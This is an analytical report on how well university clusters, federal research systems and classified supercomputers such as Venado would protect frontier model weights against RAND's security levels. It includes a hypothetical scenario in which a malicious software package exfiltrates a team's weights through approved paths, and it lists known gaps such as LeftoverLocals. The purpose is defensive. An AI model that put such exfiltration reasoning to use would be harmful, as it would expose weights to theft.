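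From the login node, the user asks the job scheduler (often Slurm) to run a program on a certain number of processors. The scheduler runs in the management zone, which ordinary users cannot log in to. They can reach the scheduler only through specific commands or interfaces, while administrators pass extra checks to enter the zone. The scheduler needs high privileges because it starts jobs on behalf of every user, so an attacker who took it over could gain those privileges.

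The job then runs on compute nodes, which different users share. Data from one job can stay in a node's memory or graphics chips (GPUs) after the job ends. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers revealed in January 2024. It let a malicious program read another program's GPU memory, which could include model weights. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs and rebooting nodes between jobs, but every reset takes time away from research.

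While it runs, the job saves its results, including any checkpoints, to a parallel file system, which spreads data across many storage servers so that thousands of processors can read it at once. The file system relies on the operating system of each connected node to enforce file permissions, which determine who may read or change a file, and does not itself check who the user is. These permissions are often all that stops one user from reading or changing another's files.

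This arrangement fails if an attacker gains administrator rights on a single compute node, since on some clusters those rights extend to every node. An attacker who connects their own machine to the file system controls all the data stored there. Giving each user or group its own encryption key separates users from one another, which encrypting the whole file system does not do, and would keep out even the administrators. Guo and colleagues highly recommend this where possible.

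A cluster's storage rules also lead users to make extra copies, which give a thief more targets. Some centres delete old files from the fast file system, so users have to move their results elsewhere. Centres often leave researchers to back up their own data.

### The Science DMZ

Researchers also exchange very large files with other institutions, and a campus firewall can slow these transfers badly. Many centres avoid the problem with a Science DMZ, a separate part of the network built for fast transfers. The Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), the US Energy Department's research network, developed the design from practices already in use at several institutions.

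In the simple version shown in ESnet's *Science DMZ Architecture*, a server that only moves files connects to a dedicated switch, which connects to the router at the edge of the campus. Incoming files pass through only those two devices. The switch enforces access control lists, which specify the addresses and ports that may communicate. Network hardware can usually apply these lists without slowing the traffic, whereas a conventional firewall also tracks every connection. ESnet's *Science DMZ Security* (2025) says some firewalls can handle 100 gigabits per second but can easily cost more than $1 million.

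ESnet's *Best Practices for Science DMZ Security* (2025) recommends defending the route with some or all of a list of other measures, depending on the risk to the data, including intrusion detection, central log collection and records of traffic flows. The transfer servers run only a few specialised programs, so they give an attacker less to exploit than an ordinary office computer would. In CENIC's *Science DMZ as a Security Architecture*, an ESnet engineer disputes the common belief that the design exists to get around security controls. Berkeley Lab has adapted the design for restricted medical data, as described in *Medical Science DMZ*.

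For model weights, though, a fast route out is a risk. At 100 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model could leave the campus in about 80 seconds. One of RAND's options for SL3 limits the output of a server holding weights to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the same file would take about 285 years. A centre could not put such a limit on its Science DMZ and still use it for fast transfers, but it could keep weights on storage that the transfer servers cannot reach.

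### Rules for open clusters

Few outside rules apply to an open university cluster. In *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024), a NIST official says that supercomputers belonging to the US government must follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which means applying controls from SP 800-53, obtaining authorisation and undergoing audits. Supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, have no formal compliance requirement. The NSF prefers to encourage good security rather than mandate it. University staff have helped write NIST's overlay for supercomputers, as the University of Arkansas' *Czarnezki Helps Develop Security Guidance for High-Performance Computing Systems* describes, but their own centres can choose whether to use it.

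The main voluntary framework comes from Trusted CI, an NSF-funded cybersecurity centre led by Berkeley Lab. According to the lab, the NSF is providing $6 million a year until September 2029. The Trusted CI Framework has 16 requirements, called Musts, which Basney (2022) groups under mission alignment, governance, resources and controls. In December 2021 the NSF aligned its own guide for research infrastructure with the framework.

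The Trusted CI Framework requires organisations to adopt a baseline set of controls. But CENIC, which runs California's research and education network, explains in *Get Your Cybersecurity Program Up and Running with the Trusted CI Framework* that each organisation may choose its own set, so two centres can follow the framework and have quite different protections. CENIC adds that organisations often have no separate budget for cybersecurity.

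Trusted CI helps research facilities adopt the framework through six-month group programmes with a three-hour workshop each month. One group consisted entirely of supercomputing centres, whose staff produced a self-assessment and a draft plan. Taking part is evidence that a centre has examined its security, but not that it has any particular control. For example, SPHERE (2026), a testbed for security experiments at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, had assessed itself against all of the framework's 16 Musts but still needed to adopt a baseline set of controls.

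Universities also set their own rules, some of them strict. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* limits accounts to people with a university appointment or specific approval, which involves screening them against lists of restricted parties. It also requires authorisation to use the machines from a country classed as a foreign adversary. A centre can be better protected than its outside obligations suggest, but an assessor has to check each centre separately.

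### Evidence on everyday practice

There appear to be no published figures on how many university centres require multifactor login, how many security staff they employ or what they log. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed the supercomputing sector in 2020 and found 66.7% of respondents deeply concerned about cyber threats, but the survey did not focus on universities, and concern about threats is a poor measure of how well a centre is protected.

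Centres differ even on multifactor login. Mississippi State University requires it for every cluster login, according to its *Security* page. In February 2024, the University of Utah's computing centre required it on only some systems and was planning to extend it (University of Utah CHPC, 2024). The centre was also looking for servers that did not need to be reachable from the whole internet, so that it could block outside access to them.

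The most detailed evidence comes from *It's almost like Frankenstein* (Nath, Soneji and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 researchers and ten administrators at 11 research universities and one national laboratory. The interviews took place between August 2023 and June 2024 and lasted 52 minutes on average. Each institution had at least a petabyte of storage and hundreds of computing nodes.

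Twelve of the 14 researchers said that access within their teams depended on trust and mutual understanding rather than formal policies. A professor typically sponsors each account and decides who joins the research group, and members of the group share its files. Several researchers found these permissions too coarse. One team copied some data into a directory for a temporary outside collaborator, then discovered that he could open the other directories in the team's folder. One researcher shared an account with four colleagues and kept the team's backups on Amazon's cloud.

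Removing access is a particular weakness. Former team members could still use a cluster because their professor had forgotten to tell the centre they had left. One administrator said that people easily remember to add users but rarely to remove them.

The study had 24 volunteers, too few to show how common these problems are. But their causes probably exist at other universities, because most have students who come and go and professors with little time to manage accounts. The problems also matter at SL2, even though its threat model excludes insiders, because an outsider who steals a student's login details can read everything that student can. Old accounts left open give outsiders more logins to steal.

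### What a controlled enclave adds

Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which the US Defense Department enforces, contains 110 requirements. They include using multifactor login for all network access, being able to trace every action to one person, blocking network traffic unless a rule allows it, and withdrawing access when someone leaves. These controls address several of the problems that Nath and colleagues found on open clusters.

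CMMC Level 2 checks the same 110 requirements. Depending on the contract, a university either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. Level 1 covers only basic protection for less sensitive contract information. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from another standard, SP 800-172, and a government assessment every three years, according to Ohio State's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*. Washington State University's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* page says the university is not pursuing Level 3.

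At least six institutions have announced that they hold Level 2. Michigan State University obtained it for its Regulated Research Enclave after an outside assessment, as it announced in *MSU achieves key research security milestone* (2026). In July 2026 an assessor found that Purdue met all 110 requirements, according to *Purdue obtains federal cybersecurity certification* (2026). Georgia Tech reports the same result for its enclave, Shield. The other three are North Carolina State University, the University of California San Diego and the Information Sciences Institute. There seems to be no official count for universities, and the true number may be higher.

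Other universities are still preparing for Level 2. The University of Nebraska had completed its self-assessments by September 2026 and hoped to obtain it by the end of the year. Washburn (2026) warned the university's defence researchers to expect significant changes, because they would have to move into a new enclave to get the required controls. A university's existing systems may therefore fall well short of SP 800-171.

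The pressure to certify has since eased. The Defense Department had planned to require outside Level 2 certification in contracts from 10 November 2026, but suspended the requirement on 13 July and gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research suggested the rule would drive many companies out of defence work. Contractors must still meet SP 800-171 and assess their own compliance. The review was still under way at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

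An enclave also remains part of its university. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee (UWM) describes its planned enclave as an isolated segment of the network, not a separate network. Washington State plans to divide the upkeep of its Level 1 environments between its colleges' IT units and central IT. Nath and colleagues studied open clusters whose administrators depended on central IT for user records and authentication. If an enclave uses central IT's login service, an attacker who compromises that service may be able to enter the enclave as a legitimate user.

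A certificate therefore applies to only one environment within an institution. The Information Sciences Institute holds a Level 2 certificate for handling sensitive government data, but it also hosts the SPHERE testbed, which had not yet chosen its baseline.

### Claimed and actual compliance

Two legal settlements are a reason to be cautious about universities' self-assessments. Both arose under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf.

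Two Georgia Tech cybersecurity officials brought such a case in 2022, and the government joined it in 2024. It concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defence research for the military. According to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025), the government alleged that the lab failed to install, update or run antivirus tools on its computers and networks. Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K* also reports an allegation that the university submitted a false assessment score to the Defense Department in 2020. The two contracts at issue were worth about $31.2 million.

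In September 2025, the university's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle the allegations. Georgia Tech denied them and argued that the security rules did not apply to its contracts. The settlement contains no admission of liability, so it does not establish that the score was false. But Georgia Tech did admit, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, that the lab had no security plan until nearly four years after it signed the first contract.

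Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) notes that Pennsylvania State University had earlier paid $1.25 million in another cybersecurity case under the same Act. Two cases are too few to show how often universities overstate their compliance, particularly since such cases usually depend on an insider coming forward. But they do show why an outside assessor's certificate is better evidence than a university's own score. While the suspension lasts, more universities are likely to have only the self-reported score.

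### Comparison with SL1, SL2 and SL3

The table compares both kinds of system with selected measures from RAND's benchmarks. It leaves out insiders, hardware supply chains, monitoring and physical security. The enclave column assumes that the university meets SP 800-171 in practice.

| Measure | Level | Open cluster | Controlled enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | SL1 | Mandatory at some centres, partial at others | Mandatory |
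| No shared accounts | SL1 | Some teams share them | Each action must be traceable to one person |
| Encryption of stored weights | SL1 | Varies by centre | Stored data needs protection, normally encryption |
| Firewall that inspects application traffic | SL1 | Often missing from the fast transfer route | Blocks traffic by default, but the university chooses the technology |
| Security updates within 21 days on production systems | SL2 | Centre sets the deadline | University sets the deadline |
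| Hardware security keys for sensitive actions | SL2 | No general rule | No specific rule |
| Control over every copy of the weights | SL2 | Users copy their own files freely | Controls on government data, but none specific to weights |
| Penetration test by an outside firm | SL2 | No general rule | No; assessors check the controls instead |
| SP 800-171 or equivalent | SL3 | No | Yes |
| CMMC Level 3 measures | SL3 | No | 24 more requirements to meet |
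| Machines used only for weights | SL3 | Users share nodes and storage | Separate from the open cluster, but projects may share machines |
| No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised users | SL3 | Owners read their files directly | Authorised researchers normally read files directly |
| Two independent security layers | SL3 | No | No specific rule |

A carefully run open cluster could meet most of these SL1 measures with commercial products, and some centres probably do. It would need multifactor login everywhere, a ban on shared accounts and encryption for the weights. A cluster that allows shared accounts or password-only logins falls short of SL1. The missing firewall matters less if the centre has the other protections ESnet recommends.

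SL2 is much harder for an open cluster because the centre would have to control every copy of the weights. RAND specifies that nobody may copy weights into an ordinary file on an ordinary file system, but training jobs on a typical cluster save them that way. The centre would need separate storage for models and a way to find stray copies, and researchers would lose much of their freedom to move their own work.

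An enclave is more likely to meet SL1 and could come close to SL2. For SL2, it mainly lacks an outside penetration test, hardware keys and rules for copying weights. A university could add all three without redesigning the enclave, and could also set the update deadline at 21 days.

SL3 would change how researchers work, even in an enclave that meets all 110 requirements of SP 800-171, because they would have to run experiments on a model without being able to read the file that contains it. RAND wants all authorised access to the weights to be restricted by an approved interface, an output limit or an isolated network. It notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work fails this test because it gives full access to the weights. SP 800-171 is meant to keep data from people without permission, so a researcher who has permission can usually open the file and copy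 it within the enclave.

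## How close does a FISMA-moderate research system come?

A federal research computer, unlike an open university cluster, needs an official to review its security and authorise it to run. If its controls work as documented, it probably meets most of SL1's requirements and some of SL2's. It does not reach SL3, mainly because researchers can still open and copy the files that hold a model.

### From rating to authorisation

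The owner of a federal system rates it by listing the kinds of information it will hold and judging the harm that a breach of each would do. The owner then chooses security controls, and an assessor tests them. A senior manager, called the authorising official, decides whether to accept the remaining risks and, if so, signs an authorisation to operate.

The official can authorise the system even if some controls are missing or broken. The system's owner lists these weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with dates for fixing them. An authorisation therefore means that the official accepted a known amount of risk, not that every control works. It lasts three years, unless the agency monitors the system continuously and uses the results to keep it current.

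There seems to be no public list of the laboratory supercomputers rated moderate. They are probably large machines for unclassified research, particularly those that also process personal, proprietary or export-controlled data. Some national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, also run classified machines, which follow separate rules.

A moderate rating also depends on what the machine held when its owner rated it. A laboratory that began training a frontier model would have to rate the new data. A careful owner would probably rate the weights high, because they are worth tens of millions of dollars and losing them might help someone build a weapon. If a moderate system holds frontier weights, its rating may be out of date.

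### The step from moderate to high

The moderate baseline has 287 controls and the high baseline has 370, so moving up adds 83, or 29%. Some of the additions, such as an outside penetration test and monitoring of accounts for unusual use, would help protect weights. Others deal with recovering from outages and would do little to prevent theft.

The upgrade would bring a supercomputer closer to FedRAMP High, whose controls RAND asks for at SL4, but the machine would still lack dual authorisation for copying the weights.

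### What the supercomputer overlay changes

Many controls in the moderate baseline suit an office network better than a machine with thousands of linked processors. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, SP 800-234, 4 May 2026) adapts the baseline to supercomputers. The final version tailors 60 controls, the same number as the public draft a year earlier.

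The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) takes the 287 controls in the moderate baseline and adds AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. Of these 288 controls, it leaves 228 unchanged, including every control on personnel, supply chains, storage media and incident response. For the other 60, it adds guidance or an explanation, sometimes for the whole machine and sometimes for one of its four zones. NIST may have reworded individual controls since this draft.

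The team included staff from six federal laboratories and agencies that run supercomputers, among them Argonne, Sandia and NASA. They wanted an overlay that was easy to adopt and did not slow the machines. Many of their changes therefore allow exceptions where a standard control would interrupt or delay a job, and several of those exceptions matter for protecting model weights.

### Exceptions that expose weights

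Nodes in a supercomputer exchange data constantly while a job runs. Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting this internal traffic may not be practical yet. They suggest instead a private network that outside machines cannot reach. Connections from outside still need encryption.

Model weights may therefore cross the internal network in readable form whenever a job loads them or nodes share updates during training. An attacker who controlled a network switch could copy them. A second, independent layer should still protect the weights at SL3 if someone gets into the private network. SL4 also calls for confidential computing.

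The overlay also loosens allowlisting, an area where the moderate baseline is ahead of RAND. Guo and colleagues consider a list of approved software impractical where researchers write, compile or bring in their own programs, because staff would have to update it continuously. They recommend instead that user software run without special privileges, stay out of the management and storage zones and, where possible, be separate from other projects. This limits the harm a malicious program can do to other teams, but not to the team that runs it, because the program has the same access to the weights as that team.

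Operators also relax repeat authentication, which makes users prove their identity again after a set time. Guo and colleagues note that operators often set the interval to infinity because a login prompt could interrupt a long download or debugging session. After the first multifactor login, users may also move between nodes under the same identity without repeating it. An intruder who takes over a session could therefore use it for a long time. The draft suggests locking the user's own screen as a precaution, which would stop a passer-by but not malware on that computer.

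A machine that rarely reauthenticates users after login falls far short of the "advanced" zero trust that RAND expects at SL3. The overlay still requires another multifactor login to switch identities, which makes it harder to get from a researcher's account into an administrator's. Administrators must also reauthenticate as normal in the management and storage zones.

The exception that most directly affects weights concerns storage. Users may not log in to the storage servers, but they can reach their data through a mounted file system, which presents remote storage as an ordinary folder. This protects the servers, but users can still open, copy or send anything in the folder. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules this out for weights by requiring an interface that resists copying.

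Two smaller exceptions affect SL2. Backing up an entire supercomputer is often too expensive, so Guo and colleagues advise operators to train users to copy their results promptly to outside archives. This is sensible for climate simulation output, but it conflicts with RAND's rule that the organisation control every copy of a model's weights. Long jobs can also outlast the deadline for installing security updates. An operator might have to cap the length of jobs or pause them to meet RAND's 21-day limit for production systems.

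### Controls that the overlay tightens

Other changes to the baseline make a supercomputer safer, such as the recommendation that operators clear the memory of GPUs and other accelerators before assigning them to the next user. Clearing the memory removes much of the risk that the LeftoverLocals flaw exposed, but it does not help if two users share a GPU at the same time. At SL3, RAND avoids the problem by calling for machines reserved for work with the weights.

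The overlay also restricts movement between zones. Access to one zone does not automatically give access to another, and users can enter only the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Administrators should reach the management zone through an approved gateway, on a separate path from users. They should use ordinary accounts for their own research, so that a faulty or malicious program does not run with full control of the machine.

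These measures make it harder for an outsider with a stolen student account to take over the whole system, which is useful at SL2, but an attacker who only wants one team's model may not need to do that.

### A model on a shared file system

Suppose eight researchers at a national laboratory train a model with 200 billion parameters. The finished weights take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The training job saves them as ordinary files in the team's folder on the parallel file system, and all eight can read the folder.

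The machine meets its access control requirements. Each researcher logs in with multifactor authentication, only the team can open the folder holding the weights, and the disks are encrypted. The encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but not from the researchers, because the system decrypts a file for any user with permission to read it.

One of the eight then installs a software package that contains malicious code. Such an attack is realistic. RAND notes that PyPI, the main public repository for the Python programming language, briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects in 2024 after a flood of malicious uploads whose names resembled those of genuine packages.

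The researcher's next job runs the package. NC State's *Research Storage on HPC* explains that code in a job on the university's cluster has the same access to storage as the user who submitted the job. This is true of any machine that relies on ordinary file permissions. The malicious code can therefore read all 400 gigabytes without guessing a password or exploiting a flaw in the system.

It then sends the files out through the access zone, the route the overlay prescribes for outside connections. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes just over five minutes. None of the access controls has failed, since the account was valid, the permissions were correct and the data left by an approved path. The laboratory would have to rely on its monitoring to notice the transfer.

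The team could tighten permissions so that only two people can open the folder, which would leave fewer accounts to attack. But the training job has to read and write the weights, so anyone who controls the job's code could still copy or change them.

To meet the SL3 requirement with an interface, the laboratory would have to keep the weights under an account that no researcher can use, run only reviewed code on them, and return results such as test scores or generated text. RAND's alternatives, an output limit or an isolated network, would suit a research team better because its members could keep writing their own code as long as the weights could not leave.

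### What auditors found at Energy Department sites

The example assumes that every control works. The best public evidence on whether they do comes from the inspector general of the Energy Department, which owns many of the national laboratories. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covers 29 of the department's locations in the 2024 fiscal year. The department had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from earlier reviews, or 30%, down from 62% the year before. The auditors made 79 new recommendations, and 120 recommendations were open at the end of the year.

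At six of the sites, the accounting firm KPMG also graded each area of security from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimised). The government considers a site effective at grade 4 or above, which means it applies its controls consistently and measures how well they work.

| Area | Sites rated effective, of six | Range of grades |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant multifactor login for privileged accounts | 5 | 2 to 4 |
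| The same for ordinary users | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Encryption and other protection of sensitive data | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Screening staff before giving them access | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Limiting and reviewing privileged accounts | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Preventing data exfiltration | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Keeping out counterfeit components | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Ongoing assessment and authorisation | 0 | 2 to 3 |

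The login results are good, and stronger than anything published about university clusters. The exfiltration results are more worrying, because RAND's levels are mainly meant to prevent exfiltration. Three of the six sites applied their exfiltration controls consistently but were not rated effective because they lacked measurements. The other three had either informal practices or written policies that they did not follow consistently.

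Individual findings show what a low grade can mean. One site had five file shares that let people open directories of sensitive information without logging in. A model stored there would have been available to anyone who could reach the network. At another site, auditors tested 15 servers in 2023 and found more than 510 vulnerabilities from missing updates on 10 of them. A year later they found 660, on 17 of the 18 servers they tested. A third site had given ten general users privileged accounts that let them change one of its applications.

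Authorisation also worked less well than the rules suggest. One system was last authorised in 2014. Staff began renewing the authorisation in the 2017 fiscal year but never finished, partly because the site had decided to retire the system, which was still running when the auditors arrived. Another site had tested only 18% of the controls on a system rated high. An authorisation letter is weak evidence of security if nobody has tested most of the controls.

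At four of the six sites, 82 of 101 systems still used Revision 4 of the SP 800-53 catalogue, which NIST withdrew in September 2021. Agencies are supposed to follow new NIST guidelines within a year, but these systems were already several years late. At least 57 of the 82 held controlled unclassified information. The supercomputer overlay is based on Revision 5, so a machine still on Revision 4 would have to move to Revision 5 before it could adopt the overlay properly.

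Contracts help to explain the delay, because contractors run most of the national laboratories and new federal rules often reach a laboratory through its contract. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026) summarises a KPMG audit that found outdated contracts, outdated security requirements and an incomplete inventory of the department's systems. The department accepted all 11 recommendations.

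The problems seem to have continued. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reports that auditors issued 33 findings in the 2025 fiscal year, 13 of which repeated earlier ones. Access controls were again a problem, in part because managers had not responded to the risks of unnecessary access. Managers at two locations disputed nine of the 73 recommendations.

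This evidence is a limited guide to supercomputers. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not name the sites, and it warns that the weaknesses may not be typical of the department because it chose systems by judgement. Many of the findings concern office computers and financial software. The specialists who run a large research machine may maintain it better than a site maintains its desktops. But those specialists often work from ordinary desktops, and an attacker who controls an administrator's computer can use it to try to reach the supercomputer.

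The audits show that a laboratory's moderate rating and signed authorisation are not enough to establish that its controls work. Because the audits cannot show how secure any particular machine is, an AI company that wanted to rent time on a laboratory's machine would need recent test results for that machine.

### Would a dedicated partition solve the problem?

A laboratory could reply that most of the exceptions in the overlay exist for open science, and that a project with valuable weights does not need them. It could reserve some compute nodes and storage for a single team and apply stricter rules there. Guo and colleagues explicitly allow operators to tailor the overlay further, and they suggest that a machine shared by separate tenants may need its own overlay.

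Weights are well suited to this treatment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the methods behind AI models, points out that an organisation can centralise weights on secure servers, while research insights spread through code, documents and conversation. It gives the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights at only level 2. A partition inside an otherwise open laboratory would similarly protect the weights strictly while allowing the people who study them more freedom.

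The partition would close several gaps. Its nodes would have no other users, so it would meet the SL3 requirement for machines that handle only weights. Administrators could block transfers to outside archives and give the project its own encryption keys. They could also shorten sessions, since only one team would be interrupted. An allowlist would be more realistic with only one set of software to approve, although AI researchers change their code often and rely on many outside packages.

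Some exceptions, however, stem from the speed of the hardware and the length of jobs rather than from open science. Encrypting traffic between nodes is difficult at such high speeds, and a team training a large model needs that speed too. Training runs can last for weeks, so updates would still have to wait or interrupt the work. Researchers would also keep direct access to the files unless the laboratory built an interface, limited output or isolated the network. Dropping the exceptions would not bring about these changes, because even the full moderate baseline does not require them.

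The laboratory would also have to decide how much of the machine to separate. Reserving nodes through the scheduler is cheap, but the reserved nodes would still share that scheduler, its administrators and perhaps the storage servers with everyone else. An attacker who took over the shared management zone could change the rules that keep other users out. To prevent this, the laboratory would need separate management servers, storage and network equipment, and a smaller group of administrators. It would then be running a second supercomputer, with its own rating and authorisation, and would lose the savings from sharing a machine.

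## What does a classified facility add, and what does it still lack?

A laboratory that needs a second supercomputer for valuable weights may already have a classified one on its own site. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore run classified machines on networks with no connection to the internet, and in 2025 one of them, Venado, began running an OpenAI model. Classified facilities come closer to SL4 and SL5 than open university clusters or FISMA-moderate systems do. But their rules protect secrets in general and omit several measures that RAND designed for weights.

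### Who sets the rules

A national security system is a US government system that handles classified information or directly supports intelligence work, military command or weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body chaired by the Defense Department, sets common rules for these systems. Its Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253) governs how owners rate them and select security controls.

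Under CNSSI 1253, a system has separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each rating determines its own set of controls, so there are 27 possible combinations. An ordinary federal system instead uses the highest of the three ratings. A machine holding weights could be rated high for confidentiality and low for availability, so it would need the controls against theft but not most of those against outages.

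Unlike NIST's baselines, CNSSI 1253 assumes that insider threats exist and that advanced persistent threats are targeting the system. This brings its threat model close to those of SL3 and SL4, but it doesn't mean the chosen controls would defeat either kind of attacker.

Other rules depend on who owns the system. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), under which each agency appoints officials to accept the risk of running its systems. The directive also encourages agencies to accept one another's decisions. The Energy Department follows its own cybersecurity order, 205.1, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, adds requirements for its laboratories.

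At a classified site, one official must accredit the rooms against a construction standard, and an authorising official must approve the computer system inside them. The authorising official must work for the government, even at Los Alamos, which a private contractor manages. As at a FISMA-moderate site, this official can accept known weaknesses, and the details rarely become public.

A network accredited for Secret information is not allowed to hold Top Secret information, and SCI needs a further approval. The law puts most information about nuclear weapons design in a separate category, Restricted Data, which can be Secret or Top Secret. A nuclear weapons computer can therefore hold some of the country's most sensitive technical data without meeting RAND's requirement of protection equivalent to TS/SCI.

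### How an isolated network works

An isolated network has its own cables, switches, servers and desktop computers. Staff who also need the internet normally use separate equipment for it. Services that an office usually gets from outside, such as software updates, have to run inside the network.

An isolated network can extend beyond one building. Two sites can exchange classified data over ordinary telecommunications lines if government-approved devices encrypt everything at one end and decrypt it at the other, so that anyone tapping the line sees only encrypted traffic. The network's isolation therefore depends on those devices and their keys, as well as on having no internet connection.

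*Security Architecture Overview*, an unsigned outline of an SL5 system, also allows a network to span several sites, but it puts two encryption devices in series on each link. The devices come from different suppliers, so if one has a flaw or backdoor, the other should still protect the traffic.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes a robotic library of magnetic tapes at Los Alamos that holds nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. A laboratory could store backups and old checkpoints this way, but not the weights of a running model, because the processors have to read them.

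### Moving data in and out

Someone still has to bring software into an isolated network and take results out, most simply by carrying a disc or drive. Staff typically check each file's digital signature, scan it for malware on a separate machine, copy it to approved media and record the transfer. Once a drive has been connected to a classified computer, they normally treat it as classified too.

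For regular transfers, a site can install a data diode, which physically carries data in only one direction. In a fibre-optic diode, the sending side has only a light source and the receiving side has only a detector. The receiving side cannot signal that data is missing, so the sender must include redundant data. If data must travel both ways, the site can use a guard, a device that checks each message against rules on format and content before passing it on.

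Files can carry malware into a classified network or secrets out of it. Before a report leaves, a reviewer has to confirm that nothing in it is classified above the level of the network receiving it. A reviewer can do this for a page of text but not for a weights file, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers what a model has learned. If a laboratory trained a model further on classified data, the model might later reproduce some of it, so the new weights would probably have to stay on classified networks permanently.

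These checks examine the content of outgoing data, whereas RAND's limits cap its volume. Under the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, transferring a 400-gigabyte model out would take eight months, even if nothing else went out. A volume limit also works on files that a guard cannot interpret, such as encrypted ones. A network can be accredited without such a limit.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

Venado opened at Los Alamos in April 2024. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine a general-purpose processor with a GPU, and 920 superchips without GPUs. In its first year, researchers used it to study new materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid, among other subjects.

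On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install models from OpenAI's o-series, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer would move to a classified network and serve researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) that the laboratory had always planned the move but that rapid progress in AI had made it happen quickly.

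On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved earlier that year and was running o3, which was then described as OpenAI's latest reasoning model. NNSA (2025) named only the o-series, not the specific model. Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and developing guardrails against biological threats. In a December discussion, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil confirmed that the company had installed a frontier model on Venado, which he called a classified supercomputer operated by the national laboratories.

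The weights of OpenAI's model must be on the classified side. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as having no connection to the wider internet, so Venado could not send researchers' questions to OpenAI's servers.

### What is public about the installation

The announcements do not give the classification level of Venado's network. Its use for plutonium and weapons research suggests that it holds Restricted Data, but that would not show whether it is approved for Secret or Top Secret, or whether it can hold SCI, so there is no public basis for saying that Venado meets RAND's TS/SCI requirement.

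Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI seems to have published whether anyone encrypted the weights before they reached Venado, or how staff checked them on arrival. It is also unclear whether the weights arrived before or after Venado moved to the classified network. The laboratory's August announcement mentions the move before the model, but Vox dates the move to August and describes earlier use of the AI system for general research. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), a magazine published that spring, says the models began running about a year earlier. The weights may therefore have been on Venado for some time before the move.

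The users are researchers at the three laboratories. According to Vox, they use the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start, but the laboratory has not published the number of users. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for work on nuclear security and said researchers with clearances would advise on safety.

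The laboratories operate the computer, but it is not clear who administers the model. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. Neither company has said whether its staff kept any access after installation, or which administrators can read the weights file, so an outsider cannot judge how many people could copy the weights.

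Los Alamos also plans two successors, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build them on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform. NNSA now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028, although Vox had reported in April that the machines would debut that summer. There seems to be no public record of which model, if any, replaced o3 on Venado, or of frontier weights being installed on another classified laboratory supercomputer in 2026.

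### Comparison with SL4 and SL5

Because the levels are cumulative, the comparison starts with two SL3 requirements.

| Measure | Level | Rules for classified systems | Venado, from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that resists copying | SL3 | No specific rule for weights | Users have a chat interface; administrators' access is not public |
| Machines used only for weights | SL3 | No specific rule | Also runs weapons simulations |
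| Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High | SL4 | Broadly similar if the system's ratings are high | Ratings are not public |
| Output limit enforced in hardware | SL4 | No general rule | Not public |
| Confidential computing, where available | SL4 | No general rule | Not public |
| Isolated network | SL5 | Normal, though controlled links to other networks are possible | No connection to the internet |
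| Protection equivalent to TS/SCI | SL5 | Only with accreditation at that level | Level is not public |
| Formally verified key hardware | SL5 | No general rule | Uses commercial chips |

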